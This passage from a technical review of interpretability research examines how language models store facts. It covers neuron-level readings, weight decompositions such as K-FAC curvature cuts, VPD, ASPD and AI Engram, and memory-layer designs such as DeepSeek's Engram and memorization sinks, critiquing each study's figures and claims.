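Cammarata's 90% figure, even if right, is about topics. The *Titanic* neuron could be involved in almost anything a model knows about the *Titanic*, including when the ship sank and who built it. If removing the neuron damaged all of these facts, that would show that the neuron helps the model represent the ship and doesn't store any single fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap read neurons mainly by what each one contributes to the output, instead of only by what makes it fire. This neuron is polysemantic when read by its inputs, since the two topics are unrelated, but it has one simple effect on the output. Under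 either reading, it contributes to at least two facts.

The neuron is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, so it may also act after the lookup is over. Earlier layers could have already identified the Gospel's author, and this neuron could just help turn the result into a word. Its readable output would then be evidence about how the model expresses the fact.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since the "John" neuron has two topics but contributes only one when the other is absent. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as one would expect from a distributed memory, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

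An invented example shows how neurons that each respond to a single topic can together produce a fact that none of them stores alone. Suppose one neuron responds to basketball players and adds 1 to the scores of "Bulls" and "Lakers". Another responds to people connected with Chicago and adds 1 to "Bulls" and "Cubs". Both fire on "Michael Jordan", so "Bulls" scores 2 and the other two teams score 1, a decoding margin of 1. Neither neuron links Jordan to his team, yet removing either one reduces the margin to 0 and also weakens the model's answers about other athletes.

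The specific information is that both neurons respond to "Michael Jordan", and their keys have to achieve this for thousands of other names as well. This may be why Shone and Dunlap found readable neurons where the Google DeepMind team found an unreadable lookup. What the neurons add has a meaning because later layers have to use it, but the way the weights sort arbitrary names into the right groups may not have one. Superposition could therefore be a poor description of individual neurons but a good one of how the layer stores facts, since many facts would share the same weights. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models stored facts far too compactly for each neuron to hold only one.

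Readable neurons can still be useful for checking whether a fact has been removed from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how the methods did this. ROME's edits similarly leave the old association in the weights. Using neurons in this way requires only that the neurons involved have recognisable roles, for which there is considerably better evidence than for each fact having its own neuron.

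## Decomposing the weights

Neuron activations and learned features exist only while a model is running, but its weights persist. A transcoder's entries needn't match any part of the layer it replaces. If researchers could split a weight matrix into meaningful parts that add up to the whole, each part would be a real piece of the model that they could delete or change directly.

The trouble is that there are endlessly many ways to split a matrix. Take a linear memory that holds two pairs, with keys k₁ and k₂ and values v₁ and v₂:

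v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = ½(v₁ + v₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ + ½(v₁ − v₂)(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ

The same weight matrix can be split into parts in more than one way. In one split the parts are the stored pairs, and in another they are mixtures of those pairs. Researchers can't tell from the matrix alone which split gives the stored pairs, so they need another criterion. Some rank the parts by how much the model's predictions on ordinary text depend on them. Others look for a split in which the model needs only a few parts for any one input.

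### Ranking parts by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the first criterion. Loss curvature is how fast the slope of the prediction error changes as the weights move in a given direction. If the slope is zero to begin with, a small move raises the loss by about

½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

so a high-curvature direction is one where even a small change does damage.

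Exact curvature is out of reach for a large model. A matrix with 10 million weights would need a table of 100 trillion numbers, one for each pair of weights. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, used an approximation from 2015 called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). It replaces the table with two much smaller matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the vector that enters the weight matrix W, and g is the gradient at W's output, which measures how the loss would change with each output number. A shows which input directions the model uses, and G shows which output directions matter for its predictions. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens of text.

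Each of these matrices has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each direction has a strength, its eigenvalue. Write uᵢ and λᵢ for the directions and strengths of G, and rⱼ and μⱼ for those of A. The weight matrix is then a sum of rank-one components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢrⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWrⱼ

Each component reads one input direction and writes one output direction, as a stored pair does in a linear memory. The component's approximate curvature is the product λᵢμⱼ.

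The method sorts the components from largest to smallest by this product, keeps the first ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component alone makes up 60% of the total, so if that is the chosen share, the method deletes the other three. The ranking does not depend on Cᵢⱼ, so the method can remove a large part of the matrix if that part lies in a flat direction.

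### Why memorized text is in flat directions

Earlier research found high curvature around memorized examples, because a slight change to the weights is enough to make a model lose the exact wording. It therefore seems odd to look for memorized text in the components with the lowest curvature.

This happens because K-FAC averages curvature over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single example in 1,000 and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction ranks lower even though it is vital to one example. Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling out, but this kind of curvature is never negative, so one example can't cancel another.

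The ranking therefore measures how widely the model uses a direction. Directions the model rarely uses will be near the bottom, whether they store a sentence, a fact about an obscure company or a procedure for an unusual task.

Before deleting anything, the researchers checked whether memorized text uses the flat directions. They used OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model whose training text is public. At the MLP input in layer 22, the bottom half of the input directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The top 10% responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

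### Removing recitation

To find memorized passages, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens from its training text and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They collected 1,000 such passages and used half to choose their settings. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could recite. The final edit kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

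They compared it with two other methods. BalancedSubnet switches off individual weights, which it selects by training on a list of memorized passages. The other method, like LASER, uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to remove a matrix's weakest directions and requires no text.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
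| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means the edited model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average (by the geometric mean), which is a considerable drop.

The quotations are the more informative test because none of the methods had used them. The passages BalancedSubnet suppressed were mostly like those on its list, while the K-FAC edit also suppressed most of the quotations. After the K-FAC edit, the model still produced some well-known text. It gave the opening words of the first Harry Potter book with only "London" inserted, and completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

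However, the SVD cut did almost as well at this size, so the result for recitation doesn't depend on curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD cut.

The edit also leaves traces of the passages. When the researchers shifted the starting position of the prompts, the average length of the exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely and expect that further training could bring some back.

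An experiment with an image classifier gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had to memorize. They assigned random labels to 10% of its training images. A K-FAC cut in two layers removed most of the memorized labels and kept what the model had learned about images in general. The model gave the random label for 81.6% of these images before the cut and 3.5% after it. It gave the true label for 10.5% of them before and 66.5% after, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

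### Recall with and without the text

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on other tasks, including questions that come with a text containing the answer (open-book) and questions without one (closed-book).

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

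The most direct comparison uses TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the researchers asked with and without a relevant Wikipedia page. The damage lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page and from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. Its selectivity, measured as in the invented example about capitals, is 0.77 (13.2/17.2). The damage harmed recall and largely spared the use of the prompt, a dissociation that the retrieval-head experiments did not show.

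On its own, this result could simply mean that recall is more fragile, which is the usual objection. BalancedSubnet is a useful control because it raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did, but lowered closed-book accuracy by only 1.4 points and open-book accuracy by 5.2. General damage to the model therefore doesn't necessarily reduce recall the most.

These figures have the form of a double dissociation, but a weak one, because the open-book loss is small and about the same under both edits.

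The results for BalancedSubnet are also inconsistent. The paper lists its score on Relations, a set of factual questions about topics such as countries' capitals, as 0.268, compared with 74.855 for the unedited model. This is either a misprint or a severe loss of recall.

Gema and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their retrieval-head study, with retrieval destroyed and recall spared. A difference in fragility can't easily explain both results, but they come from different models and tests. Showing both effects in one model would be much stronger evidence.

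### Arithmetic and rare facts

Arithmetic declined most after the edit, which would not be expected if flat directions held only facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

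Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need directions with few other uses, but they can't tell which. In the second case, the cut would have removed a general procedure that the model rarely uses. So having few uses doesn't prove that a direction stores a fact.

Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rare ones. It fell by 78% relative to the unedited model for companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers. The ordering by frequency is only approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

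The averaging argument predicts this result, since a rarely used fact contributes little to average curvature. But a model probably also recalls rare facts with smaller decoding margins, so any damage would change those answers first. Comparing rare and common facts with equal margins would separate the two explanations.

The location of the cut is another reason for caution. Computing the components requires no labels, but the researchers used labelled memorized passages to choose which layers to cut. Cutting worked best in layers 23 to 25, which are late in a 32-layer model. Tracing experiments on other models place the lookup of facts earlier, so the edit may have damaged the steps that turn a retrieved fact into an answer while leaving the stored fact intact in an earlier layer.

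### Writing new facts into flat directions

Flat directions are also attractive places to write new facts, since changes there should do little harm. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to edit models. It trains a model on new facts in the ordinary way, but before applying each update, it expresses the update in the K-FAC components and removes the part that lies in high-curvature directions. Merullo and colleagues' cut instead removes the low-curvature part of the weights themselves.

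AlphaEdit is stricter than Ikram and colleagues' criterion, since it rules out changes along any input direction in use, even where the resulting change in the output wouldn't affect the model's predictions. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, their criterion also permits every change AlphaEdit permits.

They made 3,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and had it write out its answers freely. These are the results for edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, with the questions posed in a question-and-answer format:

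| Method | New answer given | New answer given to rephrased question | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 1.7% | 73.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 50.0% |

Without that format, CrispEdit's success rate fell to 57.4%. On another dataset, WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit scored 73.9% without the format and CrispEdit scored 28.4%.

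Deleting flat components ruined arithmetic in OLMo, while writing into flat directions left it unharmed in Llama. The formula for the loss suggests that both can be true because the loss rises with the square of the distance the weights move. With a curvature of 0.1, a move of length 1 raises the loss by 0.05 and a move of length 10 raises it by 5. Setting thousands of components to zero can be a very long move, while an edit may need only a short one. The two studies also changed different MLP matrices in different models.

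The new facts might overwrite rare old ones, which would be a more serious problem. CrispEdit preserved scores on five general benchmarks even when it estimated curvature from only 100 text samples, which can't contain more than a tiny fraction of the facts stored in the model. But those benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and general skills. If rare facts depend on flat directions, as the OLMo results suggest, CrispEdit is most likely to damage those facts, and a test would have to include them specifically to detect the damage.

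### Learning the parts

K-FAC's components are perpendicular by construction, and there is no reason why a model's own mechanisms should be. Parameter decomposition instead learns the parts by training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

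where each outer product is a subcomponent and Δ is whatever remains. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle recover a memory whose keys overlap.

The parts have to meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- The parts it needs are enough to reproduce its output, whichever of the others are present.
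- Each part is as simple as possible.

The second requirement resolves the ambiguity in the two-pair memory. If the keys are at right angles and the input is k₁, the split on the left needs only the part v₁k₁ᵀ, while the split on the right needs both of its parts. Over many inputs, the split into stored pairs uses fewer parts.

To apply this requirement, the researchers train a second network that predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then weaken the unimportant subcomponents and penalise any change in the model's output.

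The third requirement is the hardest to enforce because the effects of supposedly unused parts can cancel out. Suppose 10,000 such parts each shift the score of "Paris" by 0.01, half upward and half downward. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the score by about 0.5, but removing only those that raise it lowers the score by 50. During training, VPD searches for such damaging removals, called adversarial ablations, and adjusts the decomposition so that they do less damage. Its predecessor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used random ablations. The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used components that were each as large as the entire model, so it required a lot of computation.

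### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The decomposition produced 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

The decomposition is only partly faithful. Running the model with only the subcomponents marked as having any importance raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The third requirement also holds only against a weak adversarial search. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the output's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical probabilities. After 160 steps, it was 25.3. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

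They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD preserved the model's predictions better. This setup gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders train on each layer's output. When both methods were trained on the same objective, VPD's overall lead disappeared, though it performed better on tests that differed from its training.

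VPD's clearest advantage is that it also works on attention. Its attention subcomponents typically span several heads, which may help explain why individual heads seem to do so many things at once. The subcomponents often have a recognisable role. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is".

The paper's main examples are about grammar and style. They include the choice between "his" and "her", the closing of brackets, and a manual edit to how the model predicts emotions. The choice of pronoun may draw on stored associations between words and genders, but none of these examples isolates a fact like the capital of France.

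This model also probably has too few subcomponents for each fact to have its own. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, its 28 million weights could hold about 7 million facts of 8 bits each. Even if it stored only 1% of that, it would have seven times as many facts as subcomponents. Most facts would have to share subcomponents or be among the details the decomposition loses.

### Isolating "np" and "pd"

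Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and a researcher may care about only one association. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) adapts VPD for such cases. It uses a small number of subcomponents to account for the model's answers on a few chosen prompts, while the remainder Δ handles all other text. During training, an adversary weakens Δ on the chosen prompts, so the subcomponents must reproduce the model's answers without relying on it.

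The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two very common lines of Python that continue with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 subcomponents in the VPD study's four-layer model. When the researchers decomposed each prompt separately, 18 of the 77 matched only the NumPy results, 19 matched only the pandas results, and 32 matched one or both and seemed to serve both prompts.

They then decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings and found 248 subcomponents. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one of two prompts removed that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they decomposed the model using only those two prompts, every deletion had heavy side effects.

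Their strictest test was to rewire the model. They chose two pairs of subcomponents in layer 9, one in an attention value matrix and the other in an MLP matrix. In each pair, one subcomponent was specific to NumPy and the other to pandas. Swapping the output directions within each pair made the model write "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", even within ordinary code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts. The decomposition method was not trained to make such swaps possible, so this result is good evidence that the subcomponents do what they appear to do.

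This is the closest that parameter decomposition has come to isolating a stored fact. The abbreviation isn't in the prompt, so the association must come from the weights. But the researchers call these memorized sequences, and the prompts always have the same three words. Testing for the fact in the fuller sense would mean asking the model in plain English for NumPy's usual abbreviation. The researchers consider the example relatively easy and expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work.

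The swap also does not establish where the association is stored. The attention subcomponents carry information from the library's name to the last position. Exchanging the "numpy" and "pandas" signals there would have the same effect as exchanging the stored abbreviations, even if the attention matrix stored neither abbreviation.

Redundancy is also a problem, because if two parts of a model can each supply an answer, the method may keep one and leave the other in Δ. A preliminary check found no sign of this for the two Python prompts, but found some evidence of it when the researchers extracted everything the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages. Someone trying to erase a fact could therefore delete every part the method found and still leave a copy behind.

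### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports that VPD fails on larger models and proposes an alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). ASPD learns a dictionary of activation features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one rank-one weight component that is active only when the feature is. Training compares the combined output of the active components with the output of the original matrix, so the error signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

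The experiments covered one matrix from each of three models. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it was the attention output matrix of layer 17. In one test, an AI judge was given four texts that activated the same component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Another test compared how precisely a chosen feature changed after deleting the components associated with it and after deleting random components.

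| Method | Odd text found, GPT-2 small | Odd text found, Qwen3 | Precision of edits relative to random, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 57% | 6.7 times |
| Transcoder variant | 54% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| VPD | 37% | 22% | 0.9 times |

The VPD figures come from Cao and colleagues' own runs on a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that any combination of unused parts can be removed. Its components reproduce what the matrix does on typical inputs, but they need not be the pieces that make up the matrix. The same reservation applies to transcoders, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case of their approach.

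The edits also target features rather than facts, so the Qwen3 results don't show that anyone can remove a particular fact from a model of that size. For a whole-model decomposition, the researchers returned to GPT-2 small and found an MLP component that responds to the broadcasters NBC, ABC and Fox and feeds into another that represents news more generally. This looks like stored knowledge about what these companies are, but the researchers didn't test whether the model needs it to answer a question.

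The decomposition also yielded some of the components used for in-context matching. In one induction head, a query component responds to names and a key component responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. In this case, the decomposition separated one procedure from the rest of the head's weights, which disabling the whole head can't do.

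### Computing a memory trace

Training a decomposition is unnecessary if a formula can pick out the relevant part of the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose one. An engram is the neuroscientist's term for the physical trace of a memory, and the work has no connection with DeepSeek's memory module of the same name. For each weight matrix, they compute

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

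where Σ⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the matrix's inputs for the target text, and Σ⁻ is the same sum for text whose effects should stay the same. (If the inverse doesn't exist, a standard substitute takes its place.) Subtracting W⁺ from W, in full or in part, is meant to erase the target memory.

The formula filters input directions. In the simplest case, if the target text accounts for 9 units of activity in some direction and the other text for 1, the trace includes 90% of the matrix's effect on that direction. If the figures are 1 and 99, it includes 1%. Kwon and colleagues show that the formula is closely related to K-FAC. The formula uses the input matrix A and treats all output directions as equally important.

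They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Subtracting the trace lowered the score for exact memorization from 1.0 to 0.028, compared with a low of 0.095 among the methods that rely on repeated training. The formula took about two minutes, while those methods took tens of minutes, but several of them preserved the model's other abilities better. The best of them also scored 0.95 on a privacy measure, compared with 0.65 for the formula.

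Relative to the original weights, the memory trace was strongest in the query and key matrices of attention and the gate matrices of the MLP layers. Subtracting it from these matrices alone worked as well overall as subtracting it everywhere, and leaving them out made the method fail. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the trace is concentrated there.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and gate matrices help determine which neurons respond. If these matrices no longer responded to questions about an author, the model could fail to retrieve the answers even if the value and output matrices still stored them.

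## Models built with a separate memory

Most of the methods so far search an ordinary transformer for its stored facts. A designer can instead give a model a separate memory and train everything together. This doesn't guarantee separation, because the rest of the network can still store facts. So for each design it matters what training puts into the memory, what ends up elsewhere, and how the model performs when the memory is removed.

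### A table with a million entries

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three MLP layers in Llama-style models with a large table of trainable keys and values. At each token position, the memory layer computes a query q and then

I = the k entries whose keys have the highest dot products with q

output = Σ sᵢvᵢ over the entries in I

where the weights sᵢ come from the same exponential formula as in attention. The keys and values are part of the model's weights, as they are in an MLP layer. But an MLP layer uses all its neurons for every token, while a memory layer uses only a few entries out of a million or more.

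Comparing every query with a million keys would be too slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut, which *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes as finding an entry by its row and column in a square grid. A table of 1,048,576 entries has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and each row and column has a key of half the usual length. The layer scores the rows with one half of the query and the columns with the other half, then adds an entry's row and column scores to get its total score.

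Suppose k is 2, the best two rows score 5 and 2, and the best two columns score 4 and 3. The four entries where they cross score 9, 8, 6 and 5. The layer keeps the 9 and the 8 and gives their values weights of 0.73 and 0.27. No other entry can score higher than these two, because an entry in any other row scores lower than the two entries in the same column that are in the best rows. The search takes 2,048 short comparisons instead of a million long ones. However, the entries aren't fully independent, because changing one row's key affects the retrieval of all 1,024 entries in that row. Changing one value affects only the queries that retrieve it.

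These results are for a 1.3-billion-parameter base model. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The mixture of experts gets its extra parameters from additional MLPs.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
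| Memory, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

Berges and colleagues say the gains are especially large for factual tasks. This is true when the gains are measured in points, but PIQA, which tests physical common sense, had much less room for improvement. The largest memory closes 94% of the gap between the base model and Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, 75% on Natural Questions and 81% on PIQA. By that measure, the advantage on factual tasks is less clear.

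Better answers also don't show that the facts are in the table. Training doesn't force the model to store facts there, and Berges and colleagues don't report what happens when they empty a trained model's table. The base model scores 32.6 on TriviaQA without any table, so the memory model's remaining MLP layers could presumably store many facts too. With a single shared table, three well-spaced memory layers predicted TriviaQA answers better than one did, but six did worse than three, because each new memory layer replaces an MLP layer, which does something the table can't.

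In Zucchet and colleagues' models, learning new facts damaged old ones. A table might also protect against this, because each token in a memory layer changes only the few values it retrieves. Berges and colleagues hope this will reduce forgetting, but they leave the question to future work.

### Looking up short phrases

The query of a memory layer comes from the residual stream, so earlier layers have to work out what to look up. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use the text itself instead. Their module, DeepSeek's Engram, stores vectors for sequences of two and three tokens. If each word in "Alexander the Great" is one token, the lookup at "Great" has five steps:

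1. The module treats variants of a token, such as "Great" and "great", as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens ("the great") and the last three ("alexander the great").
3. For each of these sequences, eight hash functions, fixed formulas that scatter their inputs, pick one row each from eight tables. Two phrases may share a row by accident, but they will rarely share all eight.
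4. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one and multiplies the result by two matrices to get a key k and a value v.
5. It compares the key with the residual stream h and adds αv to the stream, where α is a gate between 0 and 1. A short convolution also mixes in the results from a few earlier positions.

The gate is

α = sigmoid(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where norm rescales a vector to length √d, apart from some learned factors, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is therefore √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. In the main model d is 2,560, so a cosine of just 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99, and −0.1 gives 0.01. A slight mismatch with the context is enough to shut out a phrase.

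Engram can supply in one step the kind of combined vector that Pythia built over several layers for "Michael Jordan". Cheng and colleagues found that layer 5 of their model resembled roughly layer 12 of a comparable model without Engram, which suggests that the lookup replaces some of the computation in the early layers.

The design also limits what an entry can hold, since the retrieved vector depends on only two or three tokens. An entry for "capital of France" could point to Paris, but retrieving the same fact from "France's capital" would require another entry or help from the rest of the network. "Princess of Wales" has the same entry whether the text is about Diana or a later holder of the title, so other parts of the model have to distinguish them. *Lngram v2* (2026), which cites this work, proposes a memory of latent n-grams.

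Engram's memory doesn't contain only facts. The gates open most at the end of names like "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of set phrases like "By the way". The model computes eight gates per token, and the researchers show the ones that best fit this pattern. Engram seems to separate fixed local patterns from everything else, and only some of those patterns are facts about named things.

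To measure the benefit, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. MoE-27B is an ordinary mixture of experts. Engram-27B has fewer experts and puts the 5.7 billion parameters this frees into the memory, which feeds into layers 2 and 15.

| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
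| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 75.4 | 78.2 |

The memory helped least on the two purely factual tests. One reason may be that MoE-27B has the same number of parameters and can store facts in its experts. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models likewise stored about the same number of bits per parameter regardless of their shape. Reasoning probably improved because the memory took over routine lookups, which freed the other layers for other work. Cheng and colleagues explain an improvement on long documents the same way. After the two models had reached the same pretraining loss, the one with Engram scored 97.0 on a test of finding several hidden sentences, compared with 84.2 for the one without it.

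When the total number of parameters is fixed, giving more of them to memory helps only up to a point. In two smaller model sizes, the best share for Engram was 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle on any given token. At about 60%, the model only matched one with no memory. A larger table adds little running time, because the row numbers depend only on the text and the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%.

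### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues also set Engram's output to zero in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. It kept 81% to 93% on reading tests, which supply a text containing the answer. The selectivity of the damage, meaning the factual loss divided by the sum of the factual and reading losses, is between 0.75 (56/75) and 0.91 (71/78), depending on which tests are paired.

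The two kinds of test aren't quite comparable, because random guessing would earn 32% of Engram-27B's score on RACE-High, a four-option reading test, but almost nothing on TriviaQA. The reading scores stayed far above what guessing would earn, though, so the contrast is real.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the model's primary store of factual knowledge, but their result has another explanation, which also complicates causal tracing. Engram acts early, at layer 2, and may only identify "Alexander the Great" as one person. If later experts store the facts about him, the model could no longer retrieve them once Engram stopped identifying the name. Performance on a reading test would drop less, because the model can match the name in the question to the same words in the passage. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether facts about Alexander are readable in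 the retrieved vector itself, before it enters the network.

Another problem is that the network never ran without its memory during training. Cheng and colleagues point this out and concentrate on facts and reading because they expect the mismatch to add noise to tasks that mix several abilities. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about reasoning. For facts, the mismatch means that the drop in score may overstate how much the memory holds. The remaining score is easier to interpret, because a model that keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score without the memory must be drawing on other weights, apart from a few lucky guesses. A substantial minority of the facts therefore either leaked into those weights or were never stored in the memory alone.

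### Reserved neurons for repeated passages

If a network will have to work without its memory, it helps to train it to do so. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) apply this to verbatim memorization in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted a model to learn from repeated passages and then lose the exact wording, which is hard to remove from a finished model.

The obvious method, letting repeated passages change only a reserved set of neurons and all other text change only the rest, failed in two ways. First, the model learned more slowly because the repeated text didn't update most of its neurons. Second, removing the reserved neurons still hurt performance on new text, and the harm grew as training went on. Those neurons had been active throughout training, so the others had adapted to their presence.

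The rule that worked restricts which neurons are active instead of which ones can learn. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and 30% are sinks. Every training passage has an identification number, and

active neurons = all shared neurons + the sinks assigned to that number

Each passage is assigned 30% of the sinks in the pool. It gets the same ones each time it appears, and the other sinks are switched off. Many passages share each sink, so only the combination is specific to a passage. After training, the researchers remove all the sinks.

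The rule relies on the shared neurons forgetting. Every passage changes them, so they tend to lose the wording of one story before it appears again, but they retain what many passages have in common. The sinks for a story change less often and keep its wording. Once they predict the story well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it, much as Chen and colleagues' attention layer did not need to learn what the feed-forward layer already predicted. Because most sinks are off at any moment, the rest of the network can't come to depend on them.

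Ghosal and colleagues first trained a GPT-2-Medium-sized model on simple children's stories, with 100 of them repeated 128 times. An ordinary model's loss on those 100 stories fell nearly to zero. With its sinks removed, their model had about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized the stories, and it predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model did. They then trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still benefited from the repetition, since they predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

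When half the gap in loss remains, the model still has a lot memorized. Suppose that after the removal, the loss per token is 2.0 on new stories and 1.0 on repeated ones. The model then gives each token of a repeated story about 2.7 times as much probability as each token of a new story, and a run of ten tokens about 22,000 times as much. Loss also doesn't measure whether the model can recite a passage, and Ghosal and colleagues have yet to check whether well-chosen prompts could extract the repeated stories.

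The method depends on identifying repeated passages. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong numbers, but much less well at 50%. It can therefore isolate only wording that is repeated exactly or almost exactly. Thousands of different documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, each with its own number, so the shared neurons would learn this fact the way they learn grammar, and removing the sinks would not remove it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning numbers by topic or domain, which might isolate facts, but they haven't tried it.

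### Memories that start empty

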